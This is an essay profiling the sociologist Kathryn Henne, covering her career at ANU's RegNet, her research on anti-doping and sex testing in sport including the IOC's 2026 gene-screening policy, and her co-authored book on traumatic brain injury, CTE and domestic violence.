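# Kathryn Henne: her career and her research on regulation, science and technology

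## Education, academic posts and the directorship of RegNet

Kathryn Henne, who also publishes as Kate Henne, is a sociologist who studies how rules, tests and technologies govern people, and why they burden some people more than others. She is a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she directs the School of Regulation and Global Governance, known as RegNet, and leads the Justice and Technoscience Lab (JusTech). She has written one book on anti-doping rules in international sport and another, with Matt Ventresca, on concussion. Her lab now works on artificial intelligence and other new technologies. According to her ANU profile, the common thread in her work is the role of science and technology in governing people's health, safety and welfare.

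In Henne's field, regulation means any organised attempt to steer conduct, whether by a state or a private body. It includes statutes, sports federations' testing programmes, technical standards and a profession's shared idea of good practice. RegNet uses the term more broadly, to include built structures such as walls, on the reasoning that many things besides law steer events.

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, use them and give them authority. Its scholars often speak of "technoscience" because they treat science and technology as a single social activity that both shapes institutions and is shaped by them. A blood test, for example, depends on chemistry, but also on an accredited laboratory, a threshold chosen by a committee, and an organisation with the power to act against a person whose result falls on the wrong side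 of that threshold.

Henne uses the term "biogovernance" for the place where regulation and technoscience meet. West Virginia University's *Kate Henne, Ph.D*, a profile from around 2020, defines it as the governance of populations and individuals through science and technology. One of her projects at the time concerned people who apply for social assistance and encounter biometric authentication, which checks identity by measuring a feature of the body. These applicants must prove their identity to a machine, and anyone it misreads has trouble meeting the requirement.

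### Education

Henne told Benjamin Hosking for a 2026 profile that her interest in inequality came partly from her childhood in a small Pennsylvania town, where her house was five hundred metres from one of the largest landfills in the United States.

The earliest qualification ANU lists for Henne is a master's degree in social ecology from the University of California, Irvine, dated March 2007. ANU lists no bachelor's degree, so the subject and place of her first degree remain unclear. She received a master's in kinesiology, the study of human movement, from the California State University in August 2009. In September 2011 she completed a PhD in criminology, law and society at Irvine, and on the same day the university awarded her three graduate certificates in feminist studies, critical theory, and the anthropologies of medicine, science and technology.

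Henne's education looks much less scattered alongside her dissertation, *Imagined Playing Fields, Suspect Bodies: Sports and Politics of Bio-Citizenship*. "Bio-citizenship" is a term from the social study of medicine for the standing, claims and duties that people have because of facts about their bodies. According to *Henne, Kathryn E*, UC Irvine's record of the doctorate, Justin Richland chaired the committee, and Susan Bibler Coutin, Elliott Currie, Sora Han and Tom Boellstorff were its other members. The committee also mixed fields, as Currie is a criminologist and Coutin and Boellstorff are anthropologists.

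Each field has a fairly clear use in a study of suspect bodies in sport. Criminology deals with who writes the rules, who breaks them and who gets caught, and these may be different people. Kinesiology provides a working knowledge of the bodies being tested. Henne already had some of that knowledge, since Rutgers University Press, which published her anti-doping book, describes her as a former competitive athlete. Feminist studies is relevant to how athletes are sorted into men and women. The anthropology of science treats a laboratory as a workplace with its own customs as well as a source of results. Social ecology, the broadest of these fields, looks at people together with their social and physical surroundings. Critical theory is harder to link to any single project, but it probably shows most in her readiness to ask whose interests a supposedly neutral standard serves.

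She was already combining several of these fields two years before the PhD. Henne (2009), in *Taking a Break to Think through Gender and Regulation*, used doping as a case study and opened with the American sprinter Marion Jones. Jones had admitted lying to two grand juries, one investigating a steroid ring in the San Francisco Bay Area and the other a related cheque fraud, and was sentenced to six months in prison for perjury rather than doping. The case was well chosen for a student of criminology who was also taking a degree in kinesiology, because Jones had faced both sporting rules and criminal law.

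### From Canberra to Waterloo and back

Henne has worked at ANU twice. The first period followed her doctorate, though her profiles do not give its start date. She was there by the 2016 Rio Olympics, when Inverse's *Drug Tests Treat Athletes Like Extraterrestrials* quoted her as an ANU sociologist. During this period she was RegNet's education director. An undated ANU notice, *RegNet Education Director Dr Kate Henne recognised as Fellow*, reports that the Higher Education Academy, a British professional body for university teachers, had made her a fellow. It commends her work on the school's postgraduate curriculum and her flexible teaching of a varied student body. Teaching programmes are also the most visible part of her later record as director.

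She then moved to Canada to take up a Canada Research Chair, a research professorship funded by the federal government, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. The university's *Kate Henne* lists her in its Department of Sociology and Legal Studies. She was also a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs, in the same city, and ANU's *Fellow, Balsillie School of International Affairs* dates that fellowship from 2017 to 2020. She probably held the chair over much the same years, but her profiles don't give its exact dates.

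Henne kept ties to ANU while she was in Canada. ANU lists her as principal investigator of a project on regulatory science and traumatic brain injury that ran from April 2017 to January 2021, nearly the whole of her Canadian period. She also kept a connection to Waterloo after she left. An older profile on The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public, lists her as both director of RegNet and adjunct professor in Waterloo's Faculty of Arts.

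Her collaborations in these years went well beyond sport. She edited *Information, Technology and Control in a Changing World* (2019) with Blayne Haggart, a political scientist, and Natasha Tusikov, who studies internet regulation. The volume builds on the work of Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Strange argued that power lies partly in the ability to set the structures within which others must act, including the structure that determines who may create, own and pass on knowledge. The editors argue that control over knowledge has since become central to political and economic power. This is a claim about regulation in the broad sense, because a company that decides who can see or use data is steering conduct whether or not any law tells it to. A second edition is among the featured books in RegNet's 2026 annual report, which RegNet posted on Issuu.

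Her other work of the period returned to criminology and aimed to change how the discipline works. Henne and Rita Shah produced the *Routledge Handbook of Public Criminologies* (2020). In public criminology, criminologists take part in public argument about crime and punishment instead of writing only for each other, and the plural in the title suggests there is more than one way to do this. In 2019 Henne and Emily Troshynski published an article on "intersectional criminologies" in *Critical Criminology*. Intersectionality is the idea that race, gender, class and other lines of inequality work in combination, so that how police treat a Black woman, for example, is not simply the sum of how they treat Black people and how they treat women. The article's subtitle also lists technologies of control as a subject.

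In a paper with Jenna Harb, which West Virginia University lists under 2020, Henne applied STS to police body-worn cameras. They describe the camera as "multiple", using the STS concept of enactment, the idea that an object is what people do with it, which differs from place to place. The same camera can be a check on an officer, a source of evidence for a prosecutor and a product for the firm that sells it. Anyone who asks whether such cameras "work" therefore has to say first which use they mean. Henne and Harb have continued to work together, and their book on digital welfare states is forthcoming with Oxford University Press.

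Henne became director of RegNet in 2020. The date comes from her note in the 2024 annual report on RegNet's website, where she wrote that she had spent five years in the post. The date of her move back to Canberra is less certain. She told Hosking that JusTech began in 2019, a year before she became director and during her Balsillie fellowship.

### RegNet and its changes since 2020

John and Valerie Braithwaite founded RegNet in 2000 as the Regulatory Institutions Network. John Braithwaite is a criminologist best known for his work on restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to repair a harm, and for the theory of responsive regulation, which holds that regulators should try persuasion first and escalate to punishment only when persuasion fails. Valerie Braithwaite trained as a psychologist. The couple used strategic funding from ANU to consolidate a group of research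 centres. According to the 2026 report on Issuu, the network grew quickly between 2001 and 2004, spreading across four units of the university, with more than 40 staff and about $32 million in funding.

In 2007 John Braithwaite, Cary Coglianese and David Levi-Faur launched *Regulation & Governance*, which became the field's leading journal. The network became a school in 2016 and took its present full name. A year later ANU Press published *Regulatory Theory*, Peter Drahos's edited handbook on the field's main ideas. The range of subjects has always been wide. John Braithwaite's *School of Global Regulation and Governance (RegNet)* lists climate and energy, human rights, law and justice, health and safety, and trade and intellectual property. The staff share an interest in how people and institutions steer one another, and Henne's mixture of fields is less unusual there than it would be in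 most sociology departments.

The clearest change under Henne is in teaching. Between 2021 and 2023 RegNet developed new postgraduate degrees in regulation and technology governance. Technology governance is close to Henne's own research, and she teaches courses on contemporary issues in the field and on the regulation of disruptive technologies. In 2025 the school redesigned the degrees, shortening the two main master's programs from 72 units to 48, or from a year and a half of full-time study to one year, starting in January 2026. Jarrett Blaustein, the deputy director for education, explained that most of the students want to become better professional regulators, and a shorter degree suits people who already have jobs. For students who want to do research, the school added a 72-unit Master of Governance (Advanced), which includes a 24-unit thesis and can lead to a PhD.

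RegNet reported in 2025 that enrolments had risen by 500 per cent in three years. The rise shows that the new degrees attracted students, but its size is hard to interpret because the school did not publish the underlying numbers. The degrees were still in development three years earlier, so the comparison probably starts from a very low base.

A short course, The Professional Regulator: Foundations, has reached far more people. It is for officials who regulate in any field. RegNet designed it with the National Regulators Community of Practice, a network of staff from Australian regulatory agencies, and delivers it with the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. The course opened in 2023, and nearly 1,700 people had registered by the time of Henne's 2024 note to RegNet's readers. Not everyone who registers necessarily finishes, but that is a lot of working regulators for a school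 of RegNet's size. A year later Henne called the course the industry standard, though this is the provider's own assessment.

Henne has written that the school's successes came from collective action. Blaustein leads the teaching programme. RegValue 1.0, a tool that measures the value of a regulation as well as the burden it imposes, was mainly the work of her colleague Veronica Taylor, who led its design and its pilot with the government of the Australian Capital Territory; Henne was a co-author. There is still a good case for giving Henne a large share of the credit for the teaching, because its combination of regulatory governance and STS is more hers than the founders'. She had run education at RegNet once before, and ANU says that she spearheaded postgraduate, professional and research training programmes that bring the two fields together.

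RegNet has also moved within the university. It was part of the ANU College of Asia and the Pacific in 2021, when Henne wrote the director's message for that year's annual report, and part of the College of Law, Governance and Policy by 2026. The annual reports do not explain the move. The new college is a more natural home for the subject, although RegNet holds that regulation is more than law.

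Henne is still director as of December 2026, according to RegNet's website. She also helps to lead ANU's Integrated AI Network and, according to ANU's *About Kate Henne*, sits on the board of the university's Agrifood Innovation Institute. Outside ANU, she has been an associate editor of the journal *Critical AI* since 2022 and of *Law & Society Review* since 2026, and a board member of the Sir Roland Wilson Foundation since 2025. She has been an adjunct professor at Arizona State University's College of Health Solutions since 2020. She also continues her research on sport, leading the work on gender in HERknee, a research centre headed by Kay Crossley of La Trobe University that aims to prevent knee injuries in women and girls. Her part in it runs until October 2029.

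## The study of drug and sex testing in sport

Elite sport was Henne's first large research subject. *Tracing Olympic bio-citizenship*, her five-page paper for a 2012 symposium on Olympic research in Canada, contains the idea on which she later built her first book. She calls it athlete citizenship, meaning the special status of elite athletes. The public celebrates these athletes for their exceptional bodies, and sports authorities test them closely for the same reason.

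In the paper, she describes these athletes as a "transnational caste". A Kenyan runner and a Norwegian skier live under different national laws but answer to the same testing rules, which don't apply to most of their neighbours. Exceptional performance brings these athletes both celebration and suspicion, so a world record is also a reason to scrutinise whoever set it.

Athletes formally agree to the rules of this "caste", a slightly odd word for a group that people train for years to join. But Henne told Inverse that they must agree in order to compete, so an athlete can refuse only by giving up the competition. Those who agree must report their whereabouts every day of the year. Testers may arrive early in the morning or during a family occasion, and someone has to watch the athlete undress and produce the sample. Henne said that many women athletes had not been ready for that.

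In *Testing for Athlete Citizenship*, Henne (2015) traced how this status came about. She combined archival work at the Olympic Studies Centre with observation and interviews, and her research took her to Australasia, Europe and North America. In her methods appendix, she calls the approach "multi-sited", meaning that she followed a set of rules from place to place instead of settling in one community, as anthropologists traditionally did. This is a good way to learn how testing works and what it is like to go through, but it can't show how many athletes dope or whether testing deters them.

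In *Review of Testing for Athlete Citizenship*, the historian Ariail notes that Henne says her years as an athlete prompted the research and inclined her to be "skeptical of platforms concerned with protecting fair play". This disclosure is useful because readers can take her inclination into account.

### How doping became a moral crisis

Henne starts with the ideal of fair play. Pierre de Coubertin, who founded the modern Olympics, pictured the ideal athlete as an upper-middle-class Western white man. Henne told Inverse that early Olympic officials thought manual labourers had an unfair advantage, which helped them justify keeping the classes apart. She also objects to the phrase "level playing field", because countries differ enormously in money, coaching and medical care, and urine tests do not reduce these differences. She argues that anti-doping rules treat fairness as a matter of individual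 athletes' bodies and obscure the inequalities between nations.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) began drug testing in 1968 under Avery Brundage, its president until 1972, who was ambivalent about it. His successor, Lord Killanin, was not, and under him the IOC Medical Commission built an increasingly aggressive system of surveillance. Officials had at first condemned doped athletes as cheats who wronged other competitors. After anabolic steroids arrived in the early 1970s, officials began to see these athletes as unnatural people who had tried to "play God". Cheating in a race does limited damage, and taking back the medal repairs much of it. An offence against nature has no such limit, so the new view made it much easier to justify watching athletes all year round.

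Henne's main example of what the moral charge can do is Ben Johnson, the Canadian sprinter who tested positive at the 1988 Seoul Games. The test was correct, since Johnson had taken steroids. Henne is interested in how he went from national hero to racial foreigner. The rules required him to lose his medal, but not his standing as a Canadian.

### The worldwide code and strict liability

Sports bodies and governments set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 to bring scattered rules together. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), the first Code dates from 2003 and took effect in 2004. WADA has amended it five times since, and a revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

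The Code is not a law. Sports federations and national anti-doping bodies sign it and make it a condition of competing. Governments instead joined a treaty. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 17, 2020–21* reproduces the relevant articles, in which states commit themselves to the Code's principles and agree to adopt suitable measures, which may be legislation, policies or administrative practices. Disputes can end up at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Because the rules rest on a mixture of contract, treaty and national law, an athlete may find it hard to tell who made a particular rule.

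Henne is sceptical about how WADA gained its authority. She says it presented doping as a pervasive threat and something close to a crime, and itself as the body best placed to fight it. She also thinks WADA has an awkward incentive, because people may stop thinking they need it if it succeeds too well, and may call for its abolition if it looks incompetent. This is a fair description of WADA's position, but it doesn't show that the agency exaggerated the problem, since organisations that deal with real problems also depend on them. Her complaint about poorer countries is harder to answer. They had to accept rules that richer countries had devised, which she regards as a repetition of colonial relations.

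The Code's central principle is strict liability. If a laboratory finds a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample, the athlete has broken the rules, whatever the reason it was there. The authorities don't have to prove that she meant to take it or knew she had. A tribunal considers intent and carelessness afterwards, when it decides how long the ban should be. A swimmer who swallows a contaminated vitamin pill has therefore committed the same violation as one who injects a steroid, although their penalties may be very different.

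### Cannabis in New Zealand

Henne devotes a chapter to New Zealand, which shows how strict liability can catch athletes who were not trying to gain an advantage. Under the Code that she studied, WADA could prohibit a substance that met two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it endangers health, or it violates the "spirit of sport". Cannabis could therefore be prohibited even if it did not improve performance. It is prohibited only in competition, but traces stay in the body long after the effect has gone. A rugby player who smoked it at a party might test positive after a match the following week, and explaining that it had not improved his play would not help him.

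Henne writes that in New Zealand the athletes who used cannabis were mainly Māori men, and that recreational use had led to harsher punishment than performance-enhancing drugs had. She concludes that the national agency's tactics do not protect fair play and are "technologies imbued with cultural preferences". Her argument doesn't depend on anyone having singled out Māori players. Even if the test treats everyone alike, and a group that uses more cannabis will therefore fail it more often, the cultural preference enters earlier, when a committee decides that cannabis belongs on a list meant to keep competition fair. The Code has been somewhat closer to her view since 2021, with a ban of only three months for athletes who used cannabis out of competition and for reasons unrelated to performance.

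In the chapter, Henne also connects a campaign about purity in sport, run by the agency Drug Free Sport New Zealand, with an ideal of the nation itself as clean and Western. She borrows the term "positive racism" from the scholar Brendan Hokowhitu for praise that marks Māori athletes as primitive by celebrating their difference. The athletes she interviewed differed in their opinions of testing by race and gender, but they were all anxious about the regulations and had begun to monitor themselves.

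A later case suggests that athlete citizenship is no longer confined to elite athletes. Garlick, in *Stepping Out of Bounds*, examines a recreational golfer whom New Zealand's Sports Tribunal banned for a year. The anti-doping agency had extended its authority over recreational athletes by an internal decision, without notice, and a majority of the tribunal upheld the extension. Athlete citizenship, as Henne defines it, offers celebrity in return for scrutiny, but the golfer was scrutinised without gaining any celebrity.

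### Sex testing and the same ideal of fair play

The IOC also introduced sex testing for women in 1968, and gave the same reason for it. Henne thinks this reason fits sex testing badly, because a drug test checks for an advantage that an athlete has added to her body, whereas a sex test can disqualify her for a trait she was born with. The Medical Commission also failed to find a conclusive test. It turned to selective checks, in which officials judged whether a woman was female enough by her muscles and genitals. Suspicion at first fell largely on East German and Soviet women, and Henne argues that it has since shifted to women of colour.

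Her main example is Caster Semenya, the South African 800-metre world champion, who had faced public doubts about her sex. New guidelines in 2011 then required women with testosterone above a threshold to lower it in order to compete. Henne (2014) reviewed the history of sex testing back to the 1960s in *The “Science” of Fair Play in Sport* and argued that the science meant to uphold a strict division between the sexes had only produced evidence against it. Chromosomes, hormones and anatomy usually indicate the same sex, but in some people they don't, so somebody has to choose which one counts.

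### Reviews of the book

Ariail, then a doctoral student at the University of Miami, found the book convincing and thought that scholars of other periods could use its central concept. She expected some readers to dislike Henne's double role as athlete and researcher, but judged that the archival work and interviews supported the argument. Her one criticism is that Henne skips the 1984 Los Angeles Games. Those Games showcased American nationalism and commerce, and people commonly associate them with the start of aggressive doping by the United States. The omission matters because a book about how rich countries direct suspicion at others would have benefited from an American example.

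The publisher's page for Henne's book quotes reviews from two academic journals. A reviewer in *Sport, Ethics and Philosophy* praised her for a compelling analysis of something as intangible as a gate-keeping structure, and one in the *Journal of Sport History* noted that she also examines kinds of medical surveillance other than doping control. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books. Mary McDonald, who studies sport and society at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and John Braithwaite endorsed the book on its cover. Braithwaite, who called it "a masterpiece of hybrid governance", is a leading expert on regulation, but he also co-founded the school where Henne worked.

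### The case for protecting clean athletes

None of these assessments deals with the most obvious objection to the book, that testing exists for the sake of athletes who follow the rules. Without testing, a cyclist who doesn't want to take drugs but whose rivals take them can lose, risk her health to keep up, or leave the sport. Strict liability has a similar defence. If the authorities had to prove intent, almost anyone could blame a supplement, and the authorities would rarely win a case against a careful cheat.

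Henne told Inverse that sport needs some kind of drug regulation and that many athletes sincerely want it. At the 2016 Olympics, some had condemned their own teammates over minor infractions. She also said that policymakers had lost sight of including athletes when they wrote the rules, and that painkiller abuse was a serious health problem among the athletes she had met. In her book she asks for more trust between athletes and authorities, and for information that athletes can get without fear of punishment. These sensible reforms would help the person who takes a contaminated pill, but they would do much less about determined dopers, who have no reason to cooperate. The book is strongest on who bears the burdens of testing, and it leaves open how else to protect clean cyclists.

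### The women's category and the rules of 2026

Sex testing has changed so much since 2015 that the book's account no longer describes current practice. In 2016 Henne told Inverse that she did not expect the testosterone rules, then suspended, to come back. They did, and sports bodies have since adopted stricter ones. The IOC's *Policy on the Protection of the Female (Women’s) Category in Olympic Sport* (2026), adopted on 26 March, limits women's events at the Olympics to "biological females", starting with the Los Angeles Games in 2028.

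To be screened, an athlete gives a cheek swab, saliva or blood, and a laboratory looks for the SRY gene, which is almost always on the Y chromosome and starts male development. If the gene is absent, she is eligible for the women's category for life, unless there is reason to think the result was wrong. If it is present, she is ineligible unless further evaluation shows that she has complete androgen insensitivity, which prevents the body from responding to testosterone, or another rare condition with a similar effect. She may decline the evaluation, but she then remains ineligible. The IOC expects fewer than 1 per cent of athletes to screen positive. A federation can ask for an exemption if its sport does not depend on strength, power or endurance.

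World Athletics had already adopted the gene test. Reuters' *WTA to mandate genetic gender test* (2026) reported in July that the women's tennis tour would begin screening players this year. The tour had previously admitted transgender women who kept their testosterone below a threshold for more than two years.

The IOC bases its argument on the size of the male advantage, which it puts at 10 to 12 per cent in most running and swimming events and 20 per cent or more in most throwing and jumping events. It says the advantage can exceed 100 per cent where explosive power decides the result, as in lifting and punching, and that lowering testosterone later does not remove it. If these figures are right, women would rarely reach an Olympic final without their own category. The IOC reports broad support among female athletes, after a survey with over 1,100 responses and a series of interviews.

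Henne's work answers only part of this. Her point that sex testing penalises natural talent is weaker here, because the women's category exists to exclude one natural advantage. A category can also be useful even if its boundary is blurred, as age limits in youth sport show. Her argument about the boundary itself is stronger. She told Inverse that men's and women's testosterone levels can overlap, while the IOC says that those of healthy adult males and females do not. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the IOC counts most of the women in dispute as male. The dispute is therefore largely about how to classify them, which a hormone measurement can't settle. The IOC also concedes, by making exceptions, that the gene alone does not settle every case.

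Sex testing can also harm the women tested. Axios' *Olympics bans transgender women from female category* (2026) recalled that sports bodies had earlier dropped it partly because it distressed athletes who learned that their biology was not what they had thought. The IOC now recommends counselling and confidentiality, and says that no one should need a physical examination for the initial decision. This is clearly better than the inspections of the 1960s, but athletes can still learn the same thing from a cheek swab. Verfassungsblog's *The IOC’s Great Leap Backwards on Genetic Sex Testing* (2026) criticised the policy on scientific, procedural and legal grounds. The IOC replies to such criticism that no supranational court has found a sex-based rule of this kind to be an unjustifiable infringement of rights. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has become the latest professional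 body to oppose such testing, according to *Medical consensus builds against “sex testing” in sports* (2026) by interACT, an advocacy group for intersex young people.

### Women in Australian sports leadership

Henne's later work on gender in sport shifted its focus from athletes to the people who run sports organisations. Between June 2022 and June 2026 she led a project with Ruth Jeanes, Fiona McLachlan and Madeleine Pape. According to the Australian National University, the project aimed to understand why the increase in women playing sport in Australia has not led to parity in leadership or broad access for marginalised groups.

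In *Counting Women*, Morgan, Henne and colleagues (2024) examine the usual remedy of counting the women in senior posts and trying to raise the number. They treat it as an example of "indicator culture", the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's term for the habit of governing by numerical measures. From three case studies, they conclude that a head count does not show how gender combines with race and other inequalities, what kinds of leadership roles women hold, or what working in these organisations is like for them. For example, it would not show if a board that was half women still left the finances and the hiring of coaches to the men.

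The criticism was timely because the Australian government had announced the Australian Sports Commission's *National Gender Equity in Sports Governance Policy* in September 2024. By 1 July 2027, women or gender-diverse people must make up half of all directors, and half of chairs and deputy chairs, in the national and state bodies the policy covers. Organisations report on their own progress each year, and governments may withhold funding from those that fall short. Because funding is at stake, the quota will probably change who sits on boards faster than any study of workplace culture could. The Commission says that quotas are only one method and that cultural change matters as much.

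The project's paper *Addressing Gender Inequity in Australian Sports Leadership* appeared in the *Journal of Sport and Social Issues* in January 2026. Jude Blacklock, Henne, Kate Starre and Tate Morgan describe the situation as a "postfeminist policy paradox". Sociologists use "postfeminism" to mean the view that women have largely won equality already, and that any remaining gap results from individual choice or confidence. The paradox is probably that sports bodies adopt policies against inequality while holding a view of women's careers that makes the inequality hard to see.

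## The study of brain injury and whose injuries are counted

Henne's second large subject was brain injury. After writing about athletes who get too much scrutiny in her anti-doping book, she asks why athletes get nearly all of the attention given to brain injuries. *Violent Impacts* (Henne and Ventresca, 2025) examines how the public came to picture a brain injury as something that happens to a man playing football. The University of California Press published the book in August 2025, and it is free to read in the press's Luminos series.

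A traumatic brain injury (TBI) is brain damage caused by an outside force, such as a punch, a fall or an explosion. A concussion is a mild TBI, which temporarily disrupts how the brain works and often leaves no visible sign. Chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) is a degenerative disease that some people develop after repeated blows to the head. In CTE, a protein called tau forms tangles that damage brain cells. Pathologists can confirm CTE only by examining the brain after death, so a retired athlete who is losing his memory can't know for certain whether he has it.

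### The project and the collaboration with Matt Ventresca

ANU lists Henne's 2017–2021 project as "Tackling a Silent Epidemic: Regulatory Science and Traumatic Brain Injury". Regulatory science is research produced or used to make rules, such as a study that a league cites when deciding how long a concussed player must sit out. The first half of the title is a little awkward in hindsight, because journalists had used "silent epidemic" for children's concussions and American soldiers' injuries, and the finished book treats such phrases as something to explain.

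Matt Ventresca joined the work in 2016. He is a research associate in kinesiology at Western University in Ontario and a visiting fellow at RegNet, and he previously held research posts at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Calgary. He and Mary McDonald edited *Sociocultural Examinations of Sports Concussion* (2019), the first collection to combine several social and cultural approaches to the subject. Henne contributed a chapter on gender, parts of which reappear in *Violent Impacts*.

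The two did their research in Australia, Canada and the United States. They interviewed forty people, including athletes, campaigners, journalists, lawyers, military veterans and scientists, and observed professional and scientific conferences. They also read court cases, news coverage and scientific papers. They do not compare the three countries systematically, and American examples dominate the book. Interviews across so many groups can show how people who deal with brain injury talk about it and where they disagree, but the book has to rely on other people's numbers for how often the injuries happen.

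### Who appears in the concussion crisis

By one estimate, sport accounts for only about 20 per cent of mild traumatic brain injuries. Children, older people and victims of violence are more typical patients, but news coverage of these injuries focuses mostly on athletes.

Henne and Ventresca open with the case of Jovan Belcher, who played for the Kansas City Chiefs in the National Football League (NFL). On 1 December 2012 he murdered his girlfriend, Kasandra Perkins, in their home, then drove to the team's stadium and killed himself. The Chiefs played the next day and won. Some reporters wrote about the team's perseverance, others wrote about domestic violence, and a third group asked whether football had damaged Belcher's brain. A later examination found the degeneration typical of CTE. Belcher's mother sued the team for failing to warn him of the risk.

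In this third version Belcher is the injured person, and Perkins's death is mostly a possible symptom of his injury. The authors also point out that, although Belcher and Perkins were both Black, reporters did not mention that most NFL players are Black, or that Black women suffer violence from partners at higher rates than white women.

Law, science and the media all helped produce this kind of story, and each supplies the others with material. Sports injuries happen on camera, often to men who are already famous. When a well-known player dies, a pathologist may examine his brain, and reporters cover the findings. Families and former players sue, lawyers call scientists as witnesses, and the trial becomes news too. Leagues under pressure then pay for more research. In 2016, for example, the NFL publicised a $100 million donation to brain injury research. A woman whose partner hits her at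 home has no footage of the blow and no team doctor, and there is no league for her to sue.

Even in sport, many injuries go uncounted. Studies suggest that athletes fail to report 32 to 62 per cent of their concussions to coaches or trainers. Tyler Varga, an NFL running back, explained that a player whose place on the team is insecure may lose it if he admits to a concussion. Leagues and some players say that athletes accept the risks when they sign up. The authors answer that a player who is easily replaced and whose family depends on his salary is not in a strong position to refuse those risks.

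Their account of the law is more mixed. Washington State passed the first American youth concussion law in 2009, and by 2014 every state had a similar one. These laws generally require a doctor to clear young athletes before they play again. Washington's is named after Zackery Lystedt, who was thirteen when he went back into a football game with a concussion and suffered permanent brain damage. Ontario named its law after Rowan Stringer, a seventeen-year-old who died playing rugby. The authors argue that such laws honour white children as innocent victims, a recognition Black children seldom receive. But the laws protect Black players too. Their stronger point is that poorer Black and Brown communities have less access to flag football, which has no tackling, so boys there who want to play are more likely to end up playing tackle football.

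### How an expert panel weighed the evidence on CTE

The Concussion in Sport Group is the best example of how people decide what counts as evidence. This international panel of experts has published consensus statements since 2002, and sports bodies and doctors base their concussion guidelines on them. The IOC and FIFA, world football's governing body, have given the group money, and 32 of the 36 members of its expert panel had formal connections to sports organisations.

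The panel grades research by the Oxford Levels of Evidence, a scale from clinical medicine. The highest grades go to randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, and to studies that follow large groups for years. Reports of individual cases rank lower, as do studies that start from the disease and look back for its causes. Most CTE research falls into these lower grades because it starts with a dead person's brain. The panel therefore said in 2012, and again in 2017, that nobody had yet shown that concussions or contact sport cause CTE.

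That conclusion was useful to the leagues. Todd Ewen, a retired hockey player known for fighting who had feared CTE, killed himself in 2015. A pathologist examined his brain and found no sign of the disease. Gary Bettman, the commissioner of the National Hockey League, then cited the result when disputing that concussions cause CTE. In 2018 Ann McKee of Boston University examined the same brain and diagnosed CTE. Ewen's widow sued the league the next year, and they settled in 2021.

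Henne and Ventresca argue that the panel used the wrong standard. A randomised trial would mean giving people repeated brain injuries on purpose, and a study that follows players for decades leaves them taking hits in the meantime. A doctor may need to know what caused one patient's illness, but a public health authority can act once it knows that an activity is probably harming a lot of people. In 2022 another group of researchers applied the Bradford Hill criteria, which are meant for environmental and workplace hazards and include whether more exposure brings more disease. They concluded with high confidence that repeated head impacts cause CTE. The US National Institutes of Health had accepted a causal link a few months earlier, and in 2023 the Australian Football League adopted that view. The Concussion in Sport Group conceded only that it was "reasonable to consider" a potential association.

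The book's argument about randomised trials is clearly right. Its argument about long-term studies is weaker, because these are slow but possible, and some are under way. The book does not blame everything on money. It cites an injury epidemiologist with little personal investment in sport who said he doubted the link simply because of the methods he had learned to trust. One of the book's two authors is a party to this dispute, having been among seventeen scholars who in 2021 called the panel's process "narrow, compromised, and flawed", as the book discloses.

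A 2017 study found CTE in 110 of 111 dead NFL players, but sceptics rightly object that families are more likely to donate a brain if the player had symptoms. Estimates that allow for this put the lowest plausible rate among NFL players at 9 to 15 per cent. Newer research has raised that minimum, at least for players who have died. Berlinski (2026) reports in *The Battering of the American Mind* that 878 former NFL players died between 2016 and 2021, and that researchers examined 235 of their brains and found CTE in 215. Even if none of the other 643 men had the disease, the rate would be 24.5 per cent, so biased donation can't explain that figure.

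### Soldiers and women in brain injury research

Research funding also helps determine whose injuries scientists understand. In 2014 the US Department of Defense and the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, committed $28 million to the CARE Consortium, a programme that studies concussion in college athletes and military cadets at thirty institutions. Its leaders chose the two groups partly because both are young, fit and used to hard training. But cadets have not yet been to war, and explosions cause most brain injuries in combat, so the programme provides much less information about soldiers injured by roadside bombs than about cadets who hit their heads in training.

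It contains even less about women whose partners injure them. Researchers who study these women complained to Henne and Ventresca that they had far less funding, and one insisted that findings from soldiers and athletes can't simply be applied to these women.

Still, the CARE Consortium has produced some of the best evidence for the authors' view. Earlier research had suggested that women take longer than men to recover from concussion, and many scientists looked for the reason in hormones, nerve fibres or weaker necks. The consortium's study of women's recovery, the largest so far, found no significant difference between the sexes among college athletes who had equal access to care. Its lead author, Jaclyn Caccese, suggested that some women's sports had lacked medical staff on site, which delayed treatment. The authors think biomedical researchers overlook social explanations of this kind.

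Their criticism of laboratory science is less convincing. At a 2017 National Institutes of Health workshop on brain injury in women, a researcher reported that injured female mice explored less than males and called their behaviour "more avoidant". The authors see a stereotype of timid femininity in this wording. They may be right, but avoidance is a routine measure in experiments on mice of either sex, so the researcher may just have been using the usual term.

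By 1990, pathologists had diagnosed chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) in a woman with a long history of partner abuse. The first diagnosis in a female athlete came only in 2023, when researchers examined the brain of Heather Anderson, an Australian rules footballer and army medic. Scientists thus had early evidence that violence at home could cause the same damage as boxing or football, but most later research was on sportsmen.

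As a result, nobody knows how many women are affected. Eve Valera of Harvard Medical School has estimated that survivors of domestic abuse in the United States suffer 1.6 million brain injuries a year. An Australian news report quoted in the paper gives a figure of up to 20 million American women injured this way each year. That is hard to believe, since it would mean roughly one adult woman in seven every year. Even the lower figure far exceeds the hundreds of concussions a year in the NFL.

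### Injuries at home and at the hands of police

Henne and Ventresca support making these injuries more visible, but they see a danger in it. Police officers are often the first to reach a woman after an assault, so campaigners want to train them to recognise brain injury. Henne and Ventresca worry about "carceral creep", the scholar Mimi Kim's term for the gradual spread of policing and punishment into responses to social problems. Black and First Nations women may have good reason to fear calling the police, and a programme that reaches victims through officers may miss them or get them into trouble.

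Police also cause brain injuries. The book's last main chapter discusses this violence alongside the case of Aaron Hernandez, the former NFL player convicted of murder. McKee found CTE in his brain after he died. The authors, who had written about Hernandez in a 2020 article, argue that the attention to his damaged brain left little for the injuries that police officers inflict on people they stop or arrest. They want medical research to continue, but alongside reforms to health care, welfare and criminal justice.

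### Reviews and the 2026 prize

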